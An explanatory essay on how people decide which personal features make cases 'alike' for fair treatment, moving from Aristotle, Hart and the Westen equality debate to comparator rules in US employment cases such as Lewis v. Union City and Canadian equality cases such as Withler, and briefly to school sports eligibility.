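# Who counts as alike: disagreement over which personal features matter when people are compared for fair treatment

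## Treating like cases alike, and why people disagree about who is alike

People often explain fairness as a matter of comparison. On this view, anyone who hands out benefits or burdens, whether a judge, an employer, a tax office or a parent, should treat like cases alike and different cases differently. The maxim goes back to ancient Greece and still influences discrimination law, criminal sentencing and the design of scoring systems. American lawyers call people "similarly situated" when they are alike in every feature that matters for the decision.

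Treating like cases alike is difficult because somebody has to choose which features count. Any two applicants for a loan or a university place share some features and differ in others. The chosen features form the predictor set, which is the list of facts about a person that a rule, a judge or a statistical model may use. Two people who count as alike under one predictor set may not count as alike under another.

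In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described a just distribution as a proportion with at least four terms: two people and two shares. The ratio between the shares should match the ratio between the people, so if one person has twice the merit of another, the first should get twice as much. Quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares, or unequals equal ones. He observed that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but people disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with being a free citizen, and supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth. In the *Politics*, he wrote that equals ought to receive equal things, and that how to determine who is equal is a question for political philosophy. He thought some answers were plainly wrong. For example, if several flute players are equally skilled, the better-born among them have no claim to the better flutes.

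The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the problem its standard modern statement in "Justice and Morality", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). The members of any group of people are alike in some ways and different in others, so the maxim of treating like cases alike remains "an empty form" until someone establishes which resemblances are relevant. Hart concluded that the idea of justice has a constant part, the maxim itself, and a varying part, the criterion of likeness for a given purpose. He compared it to the word "tall", since a tall child may be the same height as a short man. The criterion is harder to settle for justice than for tallness, because people can dispute it even when they agree on what kind of case they are judging.

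Hart also saw that deciding who is alike is much easier for an official who applies a law than for a citizen who criticizes one. When a court applies the law of murder, the relevant feature, having done what the law forbids, is in the law itself. The court acts justly in this narrow sense if it convicts everyone with that feature and nobody else. Officials can scrupulously apply even an unjust law, such as one that keeps Black people out of the parks. A critic of the law must find a criterion outside it.

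### Whether the maxim is empty

The law professor Peter Westen (1982) drew a more radical conclusion in *The Empty Idea of Equality*. He argued that if the criterion always comes from somewhere else, the maxim adds nothing and lawyers should abandon it. In a reply, *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, Steven Burton (1982) laid out the steps of Westen's argument before attacking them.

In the maxim "people who are alike should receive like treatment", "alike" has to mean alike in the respects that matter morally. The maxim would apply to nobody if it required likeness in every respect, since no two people are identical, and it would require the same treatment for everyone if likeness in any one respect were enough, since any two people have something in common. But moral likeness cannot be observed the way height can. To call two people morally alike is already to apply a standard that prescribes a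 certain treatment for people of a certain kind, and whoever holds that standard already knows how to treat both of them. The maxim is therefore circular, because it means only that people to whom a rule gives the same treatment should, by that rule, get the same treatment.

Suppose a city grants a heating allowance to every household with an income below $20,000. Two households earn $15,000 each, and the city pays only one. The other has a complaint, but on Westen's account it need not mention its neighbor, because the rule covers it and the city has not paid. He regarded the comparison as rhetoric. Westen also thought talk of equality did harm, because it leads people to think they have derived a conclusion from equality when they have relied on an unstated standard. In *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland*, William Cohen applied this to American constitutional law, concluding that no standard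 drawn from equality itself will enable a court to decide whether two people are similarly situated. Some courts have since stopped using the maxim that like cases should be treated alike as a test of discrimination.

Erwin Chemerinsky's *In Defense of Equality* (1983) answered that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. Chemerinsky argued that equality is still necessary, because no other concept makes different treatment matter. He has a point, since if the city had no rule and simply paid one household, the other could at least demand a reason. But that demand is weak, because almost any general reason would satisfy it, including a racist one. Westen replied the same year that equality is empty by its very meaning, and Chemerinsky does not seem to have refuted him on the narrow point about the maxim.

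Kent Greenawalt, another law professor, found a case where the maxim seems to make a difference. Deborah Hellman (2014) retells it in *Equality Under the Law*, a workshop draft on how legal rules both create and reduce inequality. Identical twins with identical backgrounds commit a burglary together and are equally to blame. One judge gives the first twin probation. A second judge, sentencing the other twin, believes that prison is the right punishment for both. Greenawalt argued that the second judge now has a reason to choose probation. That reason comes from the first twin's sentence, since the judge's own standard of punishment calls for prison.

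Many people will find this persuasive, but the example looks different in reverse. If the first twin had gone to prison and the second judge thought probation correct, the same principle would be a reason to imprison the second twin anyway. In 1997, Christopher Peters accepted that such a principle avoids Westen's circle, since it makes one person's treatment a reason for treating an identical person the same way. He still rejected it, arguing that it either supplies no independent reason for action or contradicts itself. A more modest defense is that a legal system has good reasons, among them predictability and trust, to keep its sentences consistent. This still supports treating the twins alike as a matter of legal practice, though a follower of Westen would say that consistency is then one more outside standard.

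Greenawalt also thought that Westen had defined equality too narrowly. People use the word for the bare formula of treating like cases alike, but also for principles with content, such as the principle that parents should treat siblings equally or that race should not affect how officials treat anyone. These principles are controversial, but unlike the formula, they specify which differences to ignore. Westen preferred to call them rights, so the disagreement is partly about labels.

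Burton objected that Westen's argument proves too much. Westen had contrasted the vague idea of equality with rules, which he took to be clear enough to apply directly. But suppose a state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, and a court must decide whether this violates the right of free speech. The word "speech" does not settle the question, so the judges have to ask whether hanging an effigy is more like a public speech against the governor or more like an assault, and that is a judgment of likeness. If equality is empty because it depends on something outside itself, then rules are empty too, and Westen would have to banish both. Burton's objection is strongest where a rule is general. For the heating allowance, with its fixed dollar limit, officials still apply the rule first and judge likeness by the result, as Westen described.

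The most important reply for the choice of features came from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, a review of the book into which Westen had expanded his argument. Waldron granted that disputes over equality are usually disputes over which principle of distribution to adopt. To examine how people choose among principles, he used an example from the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991, when the Israeli government issued gas masks to citizens but not to residents of the occupied territories, explaining that there were too few for everyone. Waldron compared three rules for a shortage: giving priority to citizens, to rescue workers, or to the people most vulnerable to an attack.

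Each rule creates its own class of similarly situated people, and officials could apply any of the rules without favoritism, but Waldron thought the rules differ in whose interests they serve. Under the government's rule, everyone benefits if the rescue workers survive. Giving masks to the vulnerable brings people closer to equal protection. If people without a sealed room face a 50 percent chance of harm and everyone else faces 10 percent, masks bring the first group's risk down to close to 10 percent. Giving citizens priority offers non-citizens nothing. Waldron concluded that a deeper idea, equal concern for everyone the decision affects, counts against the citizens-first rule, but he admitted that it does not settle which of the other two is better.

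This seems about right. None of Westen's critics showed that the maxim alone can identify the relevant features, and Chemerinsky conceded that it cannot. Consistency has some value once a decision-maker has chosen a criterion, and equal concern can rule out some criteria beforehand, but several lists of relevant features remain possible.

### Purposes and goods

One way to narrow that space is to look at what a rule is for. Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek proposed this in *The Equal Protection of the Laws*, a 1949 article on the US Constitution's equal protection clause. As Hellman reports their view, whether a law treats like cases alike depends on its purpose, and people are similarly situated if they stand in the same relation to that purpose. Hart thought that a law's purpose sometimes settles the matter almost beyond dispute. If a law exists to relieve poverty, officials who administer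 it must attend to how much each claimant needs.

Hellman's example is the minimum age for a driver's license. If the purpose is to keep immature drivers off the road, the law treats a mature fifteen-year-old and a mature seventeen-year-old differently even though they are alike, and it treats a reckless seventeen-year-old the same as a careful one. Lawyers call such a rule under-inclusive where it misses people who fit its purpose and over-inclusive where it covers people who do not. Nearly every rule is both to some degree, since a rule that fitted each person exactly would no longer be general.

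The method's result depends on how one describes the law's purpose. American law prohibits "material support" to listed terrorist organizations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the plaintiffs wanted to train members of one such group, the Kurdistan Workers Party, to settle disputes peacefully under international law. If the law's purpose is described as preventing terrorism, someone who teaches peaceful methods differs from someone who teaches the use of weapons. The two teachers are alike if the purpose is described as denying these organizations any help, on the ground that every service strengthens them. The Supreme Court upheld the law. If drafters described each law's purpose to match whatever line the law draws, every law would pass the test.

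The other way is to look at the thing being distributed. The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *The Idea of Equality*, an essay first published in 1962, held that the nature of some goods sets the criterion for distributing them. "The proper ground of distribution of medical care is ill health", he wrote, and he called this a necessary truth. Where treatment costs money, the rich ill and the poor ill have the same need but receive different treatment, which Williams called irrational. Lecture notes for an MIT ethics course lay out the argument in three steps. Our reasons for distributing a good in a certain way should reflect our reasons for providing it, we provide medical care because it makes sick people well, and therefore we should distribute it according to sickness.

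In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected that if the internal aim of medicine fixes who should receive it, then the internal aim of barbering should fix who receives haircuts. But a barber who took up the trade because he likes conversation does nothing unjust by favoring the customers he enjoys talking to, and a gardener has no duty to start with the lawns in the worst condition. Nozick asked why a doctor should be different. His broader complaint was that Williams had considered only how to allocate care and had overlooked that particular people provide it, with their own reasons for doing so and, Nozick thought, rights over their work.

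The haircut comparison shows that the second of the three steps needs more argument, since people provide medical care for many reasons, including a salary. The comparison weakens Williams's argument less if we read him as criticizing a society's arrangements rather than the individual doctor. His complaint was that reasons everyone acknowledges have too little effect on what happens. Williams and Nozick still disagree sharply about whether medical care is something a society has to share out or something that belongs to its providers until they sell it, and the nature of medicine does not settle that question.

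Williams accepted that the method works better in some cases than in others. A need is logically tied to a particular good, but whether a certain merit earns a certain good is far more open to dispute. His example was the expensive private schools that the British call public schools. Critics say that intelligence and promise should determine who gets in. A defender may answer that such schools exist to maintain a tradition of leadership, and that the children of former pupils are best placed to carry it on. The two sides then disagree about what the education is for. Williams added that only a limited number of purposes could rationally justify a school.

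### Four grounds and one scholarship

Most answers to the question of which features are relevant rest on one of four grounds, or kinds of reason that justify a treatment. Desert is based on what a person has done or achieved. Need is based on what a person lacks and the good would supply. Expected outcome is based on what will probably happen if one person receives the good and another does not. Responsibility is based on what was under a person's control, and people are held to account only for that part of their situation.

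The economist John Roemer's *Equality of Opportunity* (1998) gives the best-known formal account of responsibility. Roemer divided the causes of a person's success into effort, which the person chose, and circumstances, such as parents' income and education, which the person did not. People with the same circumstances form a "type". Effort also depends on type, since a child with a quiet room and educated parents finds study easier, so Roemer compared people's effort by their rank within their type. Someone who works harder than 80 percent of her own type counts as making the same effort as someone who works harder than 80 percent of any other type. On his account, opportunity is equal when people at the same rank do equally well. Roemer left each society to choose which circumstances to include.

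Williams had anticipated the idea with an imaginary society that honors its warriors, who once came only from wealthy families. Reformers open the class to anyone who passes a test of strength, but the wealthy still win nearly all the places because the poor are undernourished. The rich reply that nobody excludes the poor for being poor, only for being weak. Williams thought this feeble, since everyone knows that poverty caused the weakness and that something could be done about it. He argued that we should regard curable conditions as part of what society has done to people, not as part of the people themselves. He then wondered where this reasoning would stop, and whether it should extend to genetic differences. Roemer's scheme does not answer that either, since it shows only what follows once somebody has drawn the line.

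For example, three students compete for one scholarship, and the committee knows each student's score on the same exam and the average score at each student's school.

| Student | Score | School average | Margin over average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 82 | 60 | 22 |
| Ben | 82 | 80 | 2 |
| Cai | 90 | 88 | 2 |

If the committee rewards achievement, its predictor set is the score, so Ana and Ben are alike and Cai leads. If it rewards achievement relative to opportunity, its predictor set is the score and the school average, and it compares the margins between the two. Ben and Cai are then alike, and Ana leads. The committee treats like cases alike either way, so the maxim gives it no reason to switch from one predictor set to the other.

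A compromise between the two rules still requires the committee to choose how much the school average should count. Suppose it subtracts only a fraction *w* of that average from each score, so that *w* = 0 gives the first rule and *w* = 1 gives the second. Ana's result is 82 − 60*w* and Cai's is 90 − 88*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.29. Cai wins below that weight, and Ana wins above it. Two committees could therefore agree that schools matter but pick different students, with Cai winning at a weight of a quarter and Ana at a third. Ben does not win at any weight from 0 to 1.

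Roemer's method would require more facts. A margin of 2 points means more at a school where everyone scores close to the average than at one where scores vary widely. If Ben's margin put him ahead of 70 percent of his classmates and Cai's put him ahead of 55 percent, the two would no longer be alike, and the committee would need every score at each school to find this out. The other grounds require different facts. A committee that goes by need would ask about family income and might ignore the exam. One that goes by expected outcome would use whatever predicts success at university. The school average could then count for or against a student, because a strong school may have prepared its students better, or a high score from a weak school may be a sign of unusual ability. The committee could tell which only from past records.

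Asking about the purpose of the scholarship, or what kind of good it is, would not be enough either. A donor who wrote "for outstanding achievement" has not said whether an 82 at Ana's school is more outstanding than a 90 at Cai's.

### Legitimate disagreement

When committee members still disagree after all this, their disagreement may be legitimate, meaning that it persists among people who share the facts, reason consistently and are not disguising prejudice. Two other kinds of dispute look the same to an outsider.

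A factual error is the simpler source of disagreement. A member who prefers Cai because she believes that Ana's school also averages 88 will change her mind when she sees the right figure. Much historical discrimination rested partly on false factual claims. Hart pointed out that people who defended denying women the vote by saying that women lacked the capacity for rational decision had conceded the principle by treating capacity as the test. They had no evidence that women lacked this capacity.

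They may not have cared about the evidence, in which case the argument was a pretext. Williams noticed that people who discriminate by color seldom say that color is their reason. They say that it goes along with stupidity or irresponsibility, and so they agree with everyone else about what would count as a reason. Their fault is that they chose the policy first and found reasons for it afterward. Waldron's comic example is the only redheaded guest at a party, who announces that redheads should always get a double helping of cake. One test for pretext is to reverse the positions and ask whether the guest would keep his principle if everyone else had red hair, or whether the committee member who insists on raw scores would still insist if her friend's child were Ana and not Cai. The test is imperfect, because a sincere person may have come to a view through self-interest, and someone arguing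 in bad faith can lie about the reversed case.

The dispute over plural voting, the proposal that educated citizens should have more votes, comes closer to surviving both checks. John Stuart Mill defended a version of the proposal. Waldron observed that the two sides can agree that intelligence tests reveal large differences among adults. They disagree over whether those differences are relevant to the right to vote, or whether a much cruder measure, which registers only that a person can reason, is enough. Better tests would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about how finely ability should be measured for this purpose.

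The definition doesn't cover someone who openly holds that certain races count for less, since that person disguises nothing and might be quite consistent. Hart thought such a morality conceivable, and Waldron quotes an English philosopher, Hastings Rashdall, who in 1907 was prepared to sacrifice the well-being of "countless Chinamen or negroes" for a higher life for fewer white men. Williams refused to call a bare preference for one color a moral principle of any kind, and thought it closer to an arbitrary act of will. If he is right, such a person has offered no reason that others could weigh. If Hart is right, the person has a moral outlook, but the commitment to equal concern, which must be in place before people are compared, excludes it from legitimate disagreement.

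## Choosing the comparison person in court: Lewis v. Union City and Withler v. Canada

Judges must decide who counts as alike because the answer often determines who wins a discrimination case. In American employment law, the question usually arises as a problem of proof. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat workers differently because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but few employers admit to doing so. A worker without direct evidence of bias therefore often relies on a comparator, a colleague outside her group whom the employer treated better in the same situation. If the two were alike in everything that should have mattered, race or sex becomes a likely explanation for the difference in treatment.

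The comparator normally comes in at the first step of a three-step procedure that the US Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). First, the worker must make a prima facie case, which is enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination. Lower courts usually require her to show that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified for the job, that the employer acted against her, and that it treated "similarly situated" people outside her group more favorably. The employer must then state a legitimate reason for its action, and the worker can try to prove that this reason is a pretext. Judges mostly apply the procedure at summary judgment, before any trial, when they decide whether a reasonable jury could find for the worker. If she relies on this procedure and fails at the first step, she loses without getting to challenge the employer's reason.

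The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had long been inconsistent about how alike the two workers must be. Some of its decisions required a "nearly identical" comparator, others accepted one who had engaged in the "same or similar" conduct, and a few applied both tests. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the court tried to settle the matter, with twelve judges hearing the case instead of the usual three.

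### A detective and two male officers

Jacqueline Lewis, a Black woman, joined the police department of Union City, Georgia, in 2001 and became a detective in 2008. She had a heart attack in 2009 but returned to work without restrictions. In 2010 the police chief required every officer to carry a Taser and, as part of the training, to take a five-second shock from one. Lewis was also due for pepper-spray training. Her doctor wrote that, because of Lewis's several chronic conditions, she would not recommend using either weapon "on or near" her. The chief concluded that a detective who could not be near a Taser or pepper spray could not do the job, and he put Lewis on unpaid leave until her doctor cleared her to return.

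Lewis could use her paid leave in the meantime, and the city told her to apply for medical leave under a federal statute. After a few weeks, her paid leave ran out and she had not finished the paperwork. The city classified her absence as unapproved and fired her. By the dissenting judges' count, she had been on leave for 21 days.

Lewis sued for race and sex discrimination and named two white men the city had treated more patiently. Sergeant Cliff McClure failed the balance part of a fitness test in 2014. The city gave him 90 days of unpaid leave to fix the problem, and he passed on his second try. Officer Walker Heard failed an agility test in 2013 and also got 90 days, but he stayed on leave for 449, much of it while his lawyer negotiated with the city over a claimed disability and an offer of work as a dispatcher. The city eventually fired him too.

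By nine votes to three, the court held that neither man was a valid comparator. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote for the majority that a worker and her comparator must be "similarly situated in all material respects". Different job titles and small differences in duties do not matter, but a comparator will ordinarily match the plaintiff on four features.

| Feature | Lewis | McClure and Heard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
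| Basic conduct | Could not do Taser training because of a chronic heart condition | Failed tests of balance and agility, which they could try to remedy | Excluded both men |
| Policy | General personnel policy, under which unapproved leave was cause for dismissal | Fitness policy, which allowed 90 days of unpaid leave | Excluded both men |
| Supervisor | The same person, by her account | The same person, by her account | Not a reason to exclude them |
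| Work and disciplinary history | Similar seniority, by her account | Similar seniority, by her account | Not a reason to exclude them |

Under the first heading, the majority compared the conditions that had put the three on leave, since none of them had done anything wrong. Exercise might cure poor balance, but Lewis had called her heart injury permanent. As for the policies, the city issued its fitness policy about two years after it fired her.

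Both results depend on how broadly one describes the feature, much as the purpose test for a law depends on how one describes the purpose. Lewis described all three as officers whom the city had put on leave because they could not meet a physical requirement of the job, and under that description they match. The majority accepted a broad description elsewhere, agreeing that a Black woman fired for routinely arriving an hour late could compare herself with a white man who routinely left an hour early, at least if the employer had no good reason to care more about mornings. The majority's distinction between curable and chronic conditions was sensible, since a department might well hold a job open longer for someone likely to recover. But the city's stated reason for firing Lewis was missing paperwork, not a poor prognosis.

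Comparing only workers under the same policy raises a harder problem, because employers write the policies and choose which one to apply. If a manager handles one worker under a strict rule and another under a lenient rule, he has made them unlike himself. Nothing in the majority's account suggests that Union City wrote its fitness policy to get around discrimination law, and employers may change their rules. Still, anyone who counts the policy as a relevant feature assumes that the employer had an innocent reason for applying it, which is often what the plaintiff disputes.

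Judge Robin Rosenbaum made a related objection in dissent. She accepted the phrase "all material respects" but thought the majority applied it too early and too strictly. In *McDonnell Douglas*, the company had refused to rehire a Black mechanic who had taken part in protests against it. At the first step, the Supreme Court required him to show only that he was qualified and that the company kept looking for mechanics. The Court turned to white employees involved in acts of "comparable seriousness" only at the third step, after the company had given the protests as its reason. Rosenbaum concluded that the comparison should start general and become more exact. If judges demand a close match at the outset, they treat the employer's explanation (a different policy, a different medical condition) as a gap in the evidence of the worker, who then has no chance to show that the explanation is false.

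Newsom replied that an employer who says nothing after the first step automatically loses, so the first step has to include something that points to discrimination. Any qualified minority worker who loses her job can meet the other three conditions, even if the employer fired her for constant lateness. This is a good argument against Lewis's request to drop the comparison from the first step, but it doesn't work against Rosenbaum's position, which would have kept a looser comparison there. Newsom's other complaint, that Rosenbaum never explained how similar is similar enough, seems fair.

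Lewis had proposed the Seventh Circuit's test from *Coleman v. Donahoe* (2012), which accepts comparators unless their differences from the plaintiff are "so significant that they render the comparison effectively useless". Judges there ask whether the two people have enough in common for a meaningful comparison and leave finer questions to the jury. Newsom thought this far too loose. He reasoned that two workers can be alike in some random respect without giving anyone grounds to suspect bias, and he found it inconceivable that nearly all of the hundreds of Title VII cases filed in his circuit each year deserved a full trial.

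Lewis had another way to prove her case, because the Eleventh Circuit also lets plaintiffs use what it calls a "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence. The full court left that theory to the original three-judge panel, which relied on it later in 2019 to revive her race and sex claims.

### The comparator after Ames

The US Supreme Court has since revisited the first step in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), without saying how closely a comparator must match. Marlean Ames is a heterosexual woman whose agency gave a lesbian the promotion Ames wanted, demoted Ames, and then hired a gay man for her old post. The lower courts rejected her claim because, as a member of a majority group, she had not offered extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The justices unanimously struck down this requirement because Title VII protects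 "any individual". They also repeated earlier warnings against rigid versions of the first step, which a plaintiff can pass by showing that an employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination.

The Dallas school district fired Joe Bravo, a Mexican American, after six students accused him of making racially insensitive remarks. He argued that *Ames* had removed the need for a comparator. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in June 2026 in *Bravo v. Dallas Independent School District*. The panel read *Ames* as a ruling about unequal burdens on different groups and considered the circuit's own case law flexible enough to survive. But that case law still requires a comparator in "nearly identical circumstances", wording that the Eleventh Circuit had abandoned for fear that it led judges to dismiss good claims by reflex.

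In a footnote, the Fifth Circuit panel acknowledged a contrary decision, *Tynes v. Florida Department of Juvenile Justice* (2023). In that case, the Eleventh Circuit let a plaintiff without a comparator survive summary judgment, reasoning that the first step is a tool for organizing evidence and not a definition of discrimination. The footnote also listed several Fifth Circuit judges who had criticized their own court's approach. The Supreme Court declined to hear Bravo's appeal in November 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit*.

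The *McDonnell Douglas* procedure may not last. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, suggested in a separate opinion in *Ames* that the Court consider sweeping changes to it, the National Law Review reported. Adler-Paindiris, Burnette and Shields (2026) noted in *What To Know As Courts Rethink McDonnell-Douglas* that the Court passed up a chance to do so in January. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, that case was the petition of a Dr. Licinio, who said that a university had demoted him in retaliation. The Court does not endorse a lower court's decision by declining to review it, so the appeals courts remain divided. A worker in Texas who relies on the procedure still needs a closely matched colleague, while a worker in Georgia may get to trial without one.

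### Pregnancy and the two kinds of equality

For pregnancy claims, Congress has chosen the relevant feature. The Pregnancy Discrimination Act requires employers to treat pregnant workers the same as others who are "similar in their ability or inability to work". By that criterion alone, Lewis, McClure and Heard would have been alike, since the city had judged all three unfit for duty. Newsom pointed out that the rest of Title VII contains no such instruction, so courts had to work out their own list of relevant features.

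Canadian judges once handled pregnancy claims differently. In *Bliss v. Attorney General of Canada* (1979), a woman who was denied unemployment benefits because she was pregnant claimed sex discrimination under the Canadian Bill of Rights, a statute that predates the country's constitutional bill of rights. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected her claim because the law treated all pregnant people alike. A study by the Library of Parliament, which does research for Canadian legislators, cites *Bliss* as an example of formal equality, the view that a law is fair if it treats everyone who is similarly situated the same way.

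The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms replaced that regime with a stronger guarantee. Section 15, in force since 1985, promises equal protection and equal benefit of the law without discrimination, and lists race, sex, age and disability among the forbidden grounds. The first case under it, *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989), involved a British lawyer whom the province barred from practice because he was not a Canadian citizen. Justice William McIntyre called the similarly situated test "seriously deficient". He argued that judges could have used it to uphold Hitler's Nuremberg laws, or the racial segregation that the US Supreme Court permitted in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), since both treated the members of each group alike. He looked instead at a law's effects and defined discrimination as a distinction based on personal characteristics that burdens some people or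 denies them advantages that others have. Canadian lawyers now call this approach substantive equality.

A defender of treating like cases alike could answer that the judges in *Bliss* compared the wrong people. If they had compared a pregnant woman with other unemployed workers who were equally able to work, the same maxim would have supported her claim. This reply is fair, but it concedes Westen's point that the standard comes from outside the maxim. The test in *Bliss* gave judges no reason to prefer one comparison to the other. McIntyre's approach does, because it requires them to ask whom the rule hurts.

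### Why Canada gave up the mirror group

Comparison with a matched group returned to Canadian law. In *Law v. Canada* (1999), the Court set out guidelines that lower courts turned into a fixed test, and claimants had to show that they were treated worse than a comparable group. By 2004 the judges were asking for a "mirror" comparator group, one that shares every characteristic of the claimants relevant to the benefit, except the personal characteristic on which they base their claim.

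Claimants often lost at this stage. In *Hodge v. Canada* (2004), a woman sought a survivor's pension after the death of a man with whom she had lived without marrying. She compared herself with married spouses, but she had separated from him before he died, and the Court decided that she was only a former partner. In *Auton v. British Columbia* (2004), families wanted the province to pay for an intensive therapy for their autistic children. They compared the children with children who had no disability and with adults who had a mental illness. The Court instead compared them with people who had no disability, or a non-mental one, and who wanted funding for an optional new therapy that doctors had only recently recognized. Nobody had gathered evidence about such people, so the families could not show that the province treated them better than the children.

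The Supreme Court of Canada's *Withler v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2011) ended this requirement. Hazel Withler and Joan Fitzsimonds represented widows and widowers of federal civil servants and members of the armed forces. When a plan member died, the surviving spouse normally received a lump sum of twice the member's salary. The sum fell by 10 percent for each year a civil servant was over 65 or a member of the forces was over 60. The widow of a civil servant earning $50,000 would receive $100,000 if he died at 64 and $50,000 if he died at 70. The plaintiffs called this age discrimination and sought about $2.3 billion for the civil service families and $285 million for the military ones.

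The lower-court judges had disagreed about the right comparison. The trial judge reluctantly used everyone who had received the full lump sum. On appeal, the widows asked to be compared only with spouses who had received the full lump sum and were also entitled to a survivor's pension. Everyone in this narrower group has a pension, so the only remaining difference is the husband's age, and the widows' smaller payment looks like a penalty for it. The broader group includes young widows with little or no pension, and the larger payment helps make up for that. Two of the three appeal judges kept the broader group and found no discrimination. The third, Anne Rowles, adopted the narrower one and would have ruled for the widows.

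The Supreme Court's unanimous judgment, by Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and Justice Rosalie Abella, set out several objections to mirror groups. Defining the group may settle the case before anyone asks whether the law does harm. Judges look for sameness when they should look for disadvantage. A group that differs from the claimant in only one characteristic suits poorly when someone faces discrimination on a combination of grounds, such as race and sex together. Some claimants are so unlike everyone else that no matching group exists, and that may be why the law has failed them. Claimants also spend money collecting evidence about one group, only for a judge to substitute another. The justices added that "rational people may differ on what characteristics are relevant", and cited the widows' case as an example.

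The Supreme Court of Canada kept comparison in the two-step test it confirmed in Withler. A claimant must first show that the law draws a distinction on a ground listed in section 15 or a similar one. To establish a distinction, she needs to show only that others receive a benefit she does not, or that she carries a burden they do not. Judges then examine the full context to decide whether the distinction perpetuates disadvantage or prejudice, or rests on a stereotype.

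The widows passed the first step easily because the age rule was in the statutes. They lost at the second because the justices looked at the whole package of benefits over a working life. For a young employee's family, the lump sum was life insurance against a death that would leave the spouse without an adequate pension. For an older employee's family, it was meant to help with the costs of a final illness and a funeral. A survivor's pension worth half the member's own, along with health and dental plans, provided for the years ahead. Every member of the class received such a pension, and the trial judge had found them better able than most Canadians to meet their expenses.

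The widows reasonably replied that the costs of a last illness rise with age while the payment falls. The justices accepted that the plan fit the widows' needs imperfectly, but they did not require a perfect fit from a plan that serves many groups. Critics of mirror groups had argued that they made it too hard for claimants to win. But in this case, only the comparison with a narrow mirror group had persuaded a judge to side with the widows, and the Court rejected that comparison because it left out too much context.

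### Fraser, Sharma and the return of comparison

Later rulings changed the second step but did not bring back the mirror group. By 2015 the Court had made clear that claimants do not need to prove prejudice or stereotyping, and that it is enough if the law reinforces, perpetuates or worsens a disadvantage. *Fraser v. Canada* (2020) applied this test to a rule that did not mention sex. Three retired members of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had shared jobs, working reduced hours, under a program that mostly women used, usually to look after children. The pension plan let officers who had been suspended or had taken unpaid leave buy back the pension credit they had lost, but it did not let job-sharers do the same. The majority found a violation. A court that required a mirror group could easily have had trouble deciding whether job-sharers were comparable to officers who were suspended or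 on unpaid leave.

Justices Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe dissented, calling substantive equality "an open-ended and undisciplined rhetorical device" that lets judges enforce their own policy preferences. Two years later they wrote for a narrow majority in *R. v. Sharma* (2022). An Indigenous woman who had pleaded guilty to importing drugs challenged rules that barred her from serving her sentence in the community. The majority held that when a law is neutral on its face, the claimant must prove that it creates or contributes to a disproportionate impact on her group, compared with other groups or the population at large, and that she had not produced enough evidence of this. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, dissenting, called the majority's supposed clarifications a "wholesale revision" that made both steps of the test harder to meet.

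The two steps remained in place after *Sharma*. In *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024), the Court used them to find that a rule requiring a First Nation's elected leaders to live on its land discriminated, on its face, against members living elsewhere, although a different section of the Charter protected the rule. *Sharma* shows that claimants must still compare themselves with others. They no longer have to find a group that matches them exactly, but if the law is neutral on its face, they need evidence of how other people fare under it.

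### Exchanging the two methods

The American and Canadian courts used comparison for different purposes. No one could directly observe whether race or sex had influenced the chief in Union City, so the comparator was a way to detect a hidden motive. In Withler, Parliament had written the age-based reduction in the widows' payments into the statutes, so the dispute was over whether the reduction was wrong. Lewis would therefore gain less from the Canadian method than it might seem. She would still need evidence that the city had treated her worse because of a protected trait, and its treatment of other officers would be an obvious source of that evidence.

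Strict matching works badly in small workplaces. Suppose a police department has 64 officers, and half share each of Newsom's four features with the plaintiff, independently of the other features. Only four officers match her on all of them. If half of those are of her own race or sex, two possible comparators remain, and quite likely neither has ever been in a similar dispute with the chief. An employer with thousands of workers has matches for almost anyone, so the same standard protects its employees better. The "convincing mosaic" eases this problem, but it does so by allowing evidence that no checklist specifies beforehand.

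Full-context review has the opposite weakness of giving officials less certainty in advance. An official drafting a pension plan can learn from the Supreme Court of Canada that age limits need to be "generally appropriate", but the list of considerations is open, and some of them, such as how well-off the survivors turn out to be, may not be known until years later. An American personnel manager can at least check whether two workers had the same supervisor and broke the same rule, though this may not give much certainty either. In Lewis's case, the original panel found in 2017 that McClure and Heard were good comparators, and the full court found on the same facts that they were not. In Canada, the trial judge, the majority on appeal and all nine justices agreed that the widows should lose, though they did not all use the same method.

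## School sports: West Virginia v. B.P.J.

The judges in *Lewis* and *Withler* disagreed about whom to compare with the person complaining. In a recent American case about school sports, the two sides agreed on the groups but disagreed about which facts about a student should decide which group that student plays in. Both sides accepted that schools may run separate girls' teams, because males are on average bigger, stronger and faster, and that schools may keep most boys off those teams.

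In *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* (2026), decided on June 30, the Supreme Court upheld laws in West Virginia and Idaho that reserve girls' and women's school teams for students who are biologically female. By the Court's count, 27 states have passed such laws. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for six justices. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented from the main part of the ruling. Kavanaugh described the students at issue as "biological males who identify as female". Sotomayor called them transgender girls, as does the Congressional Research Service's summary for lawmakers, *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* (2026).

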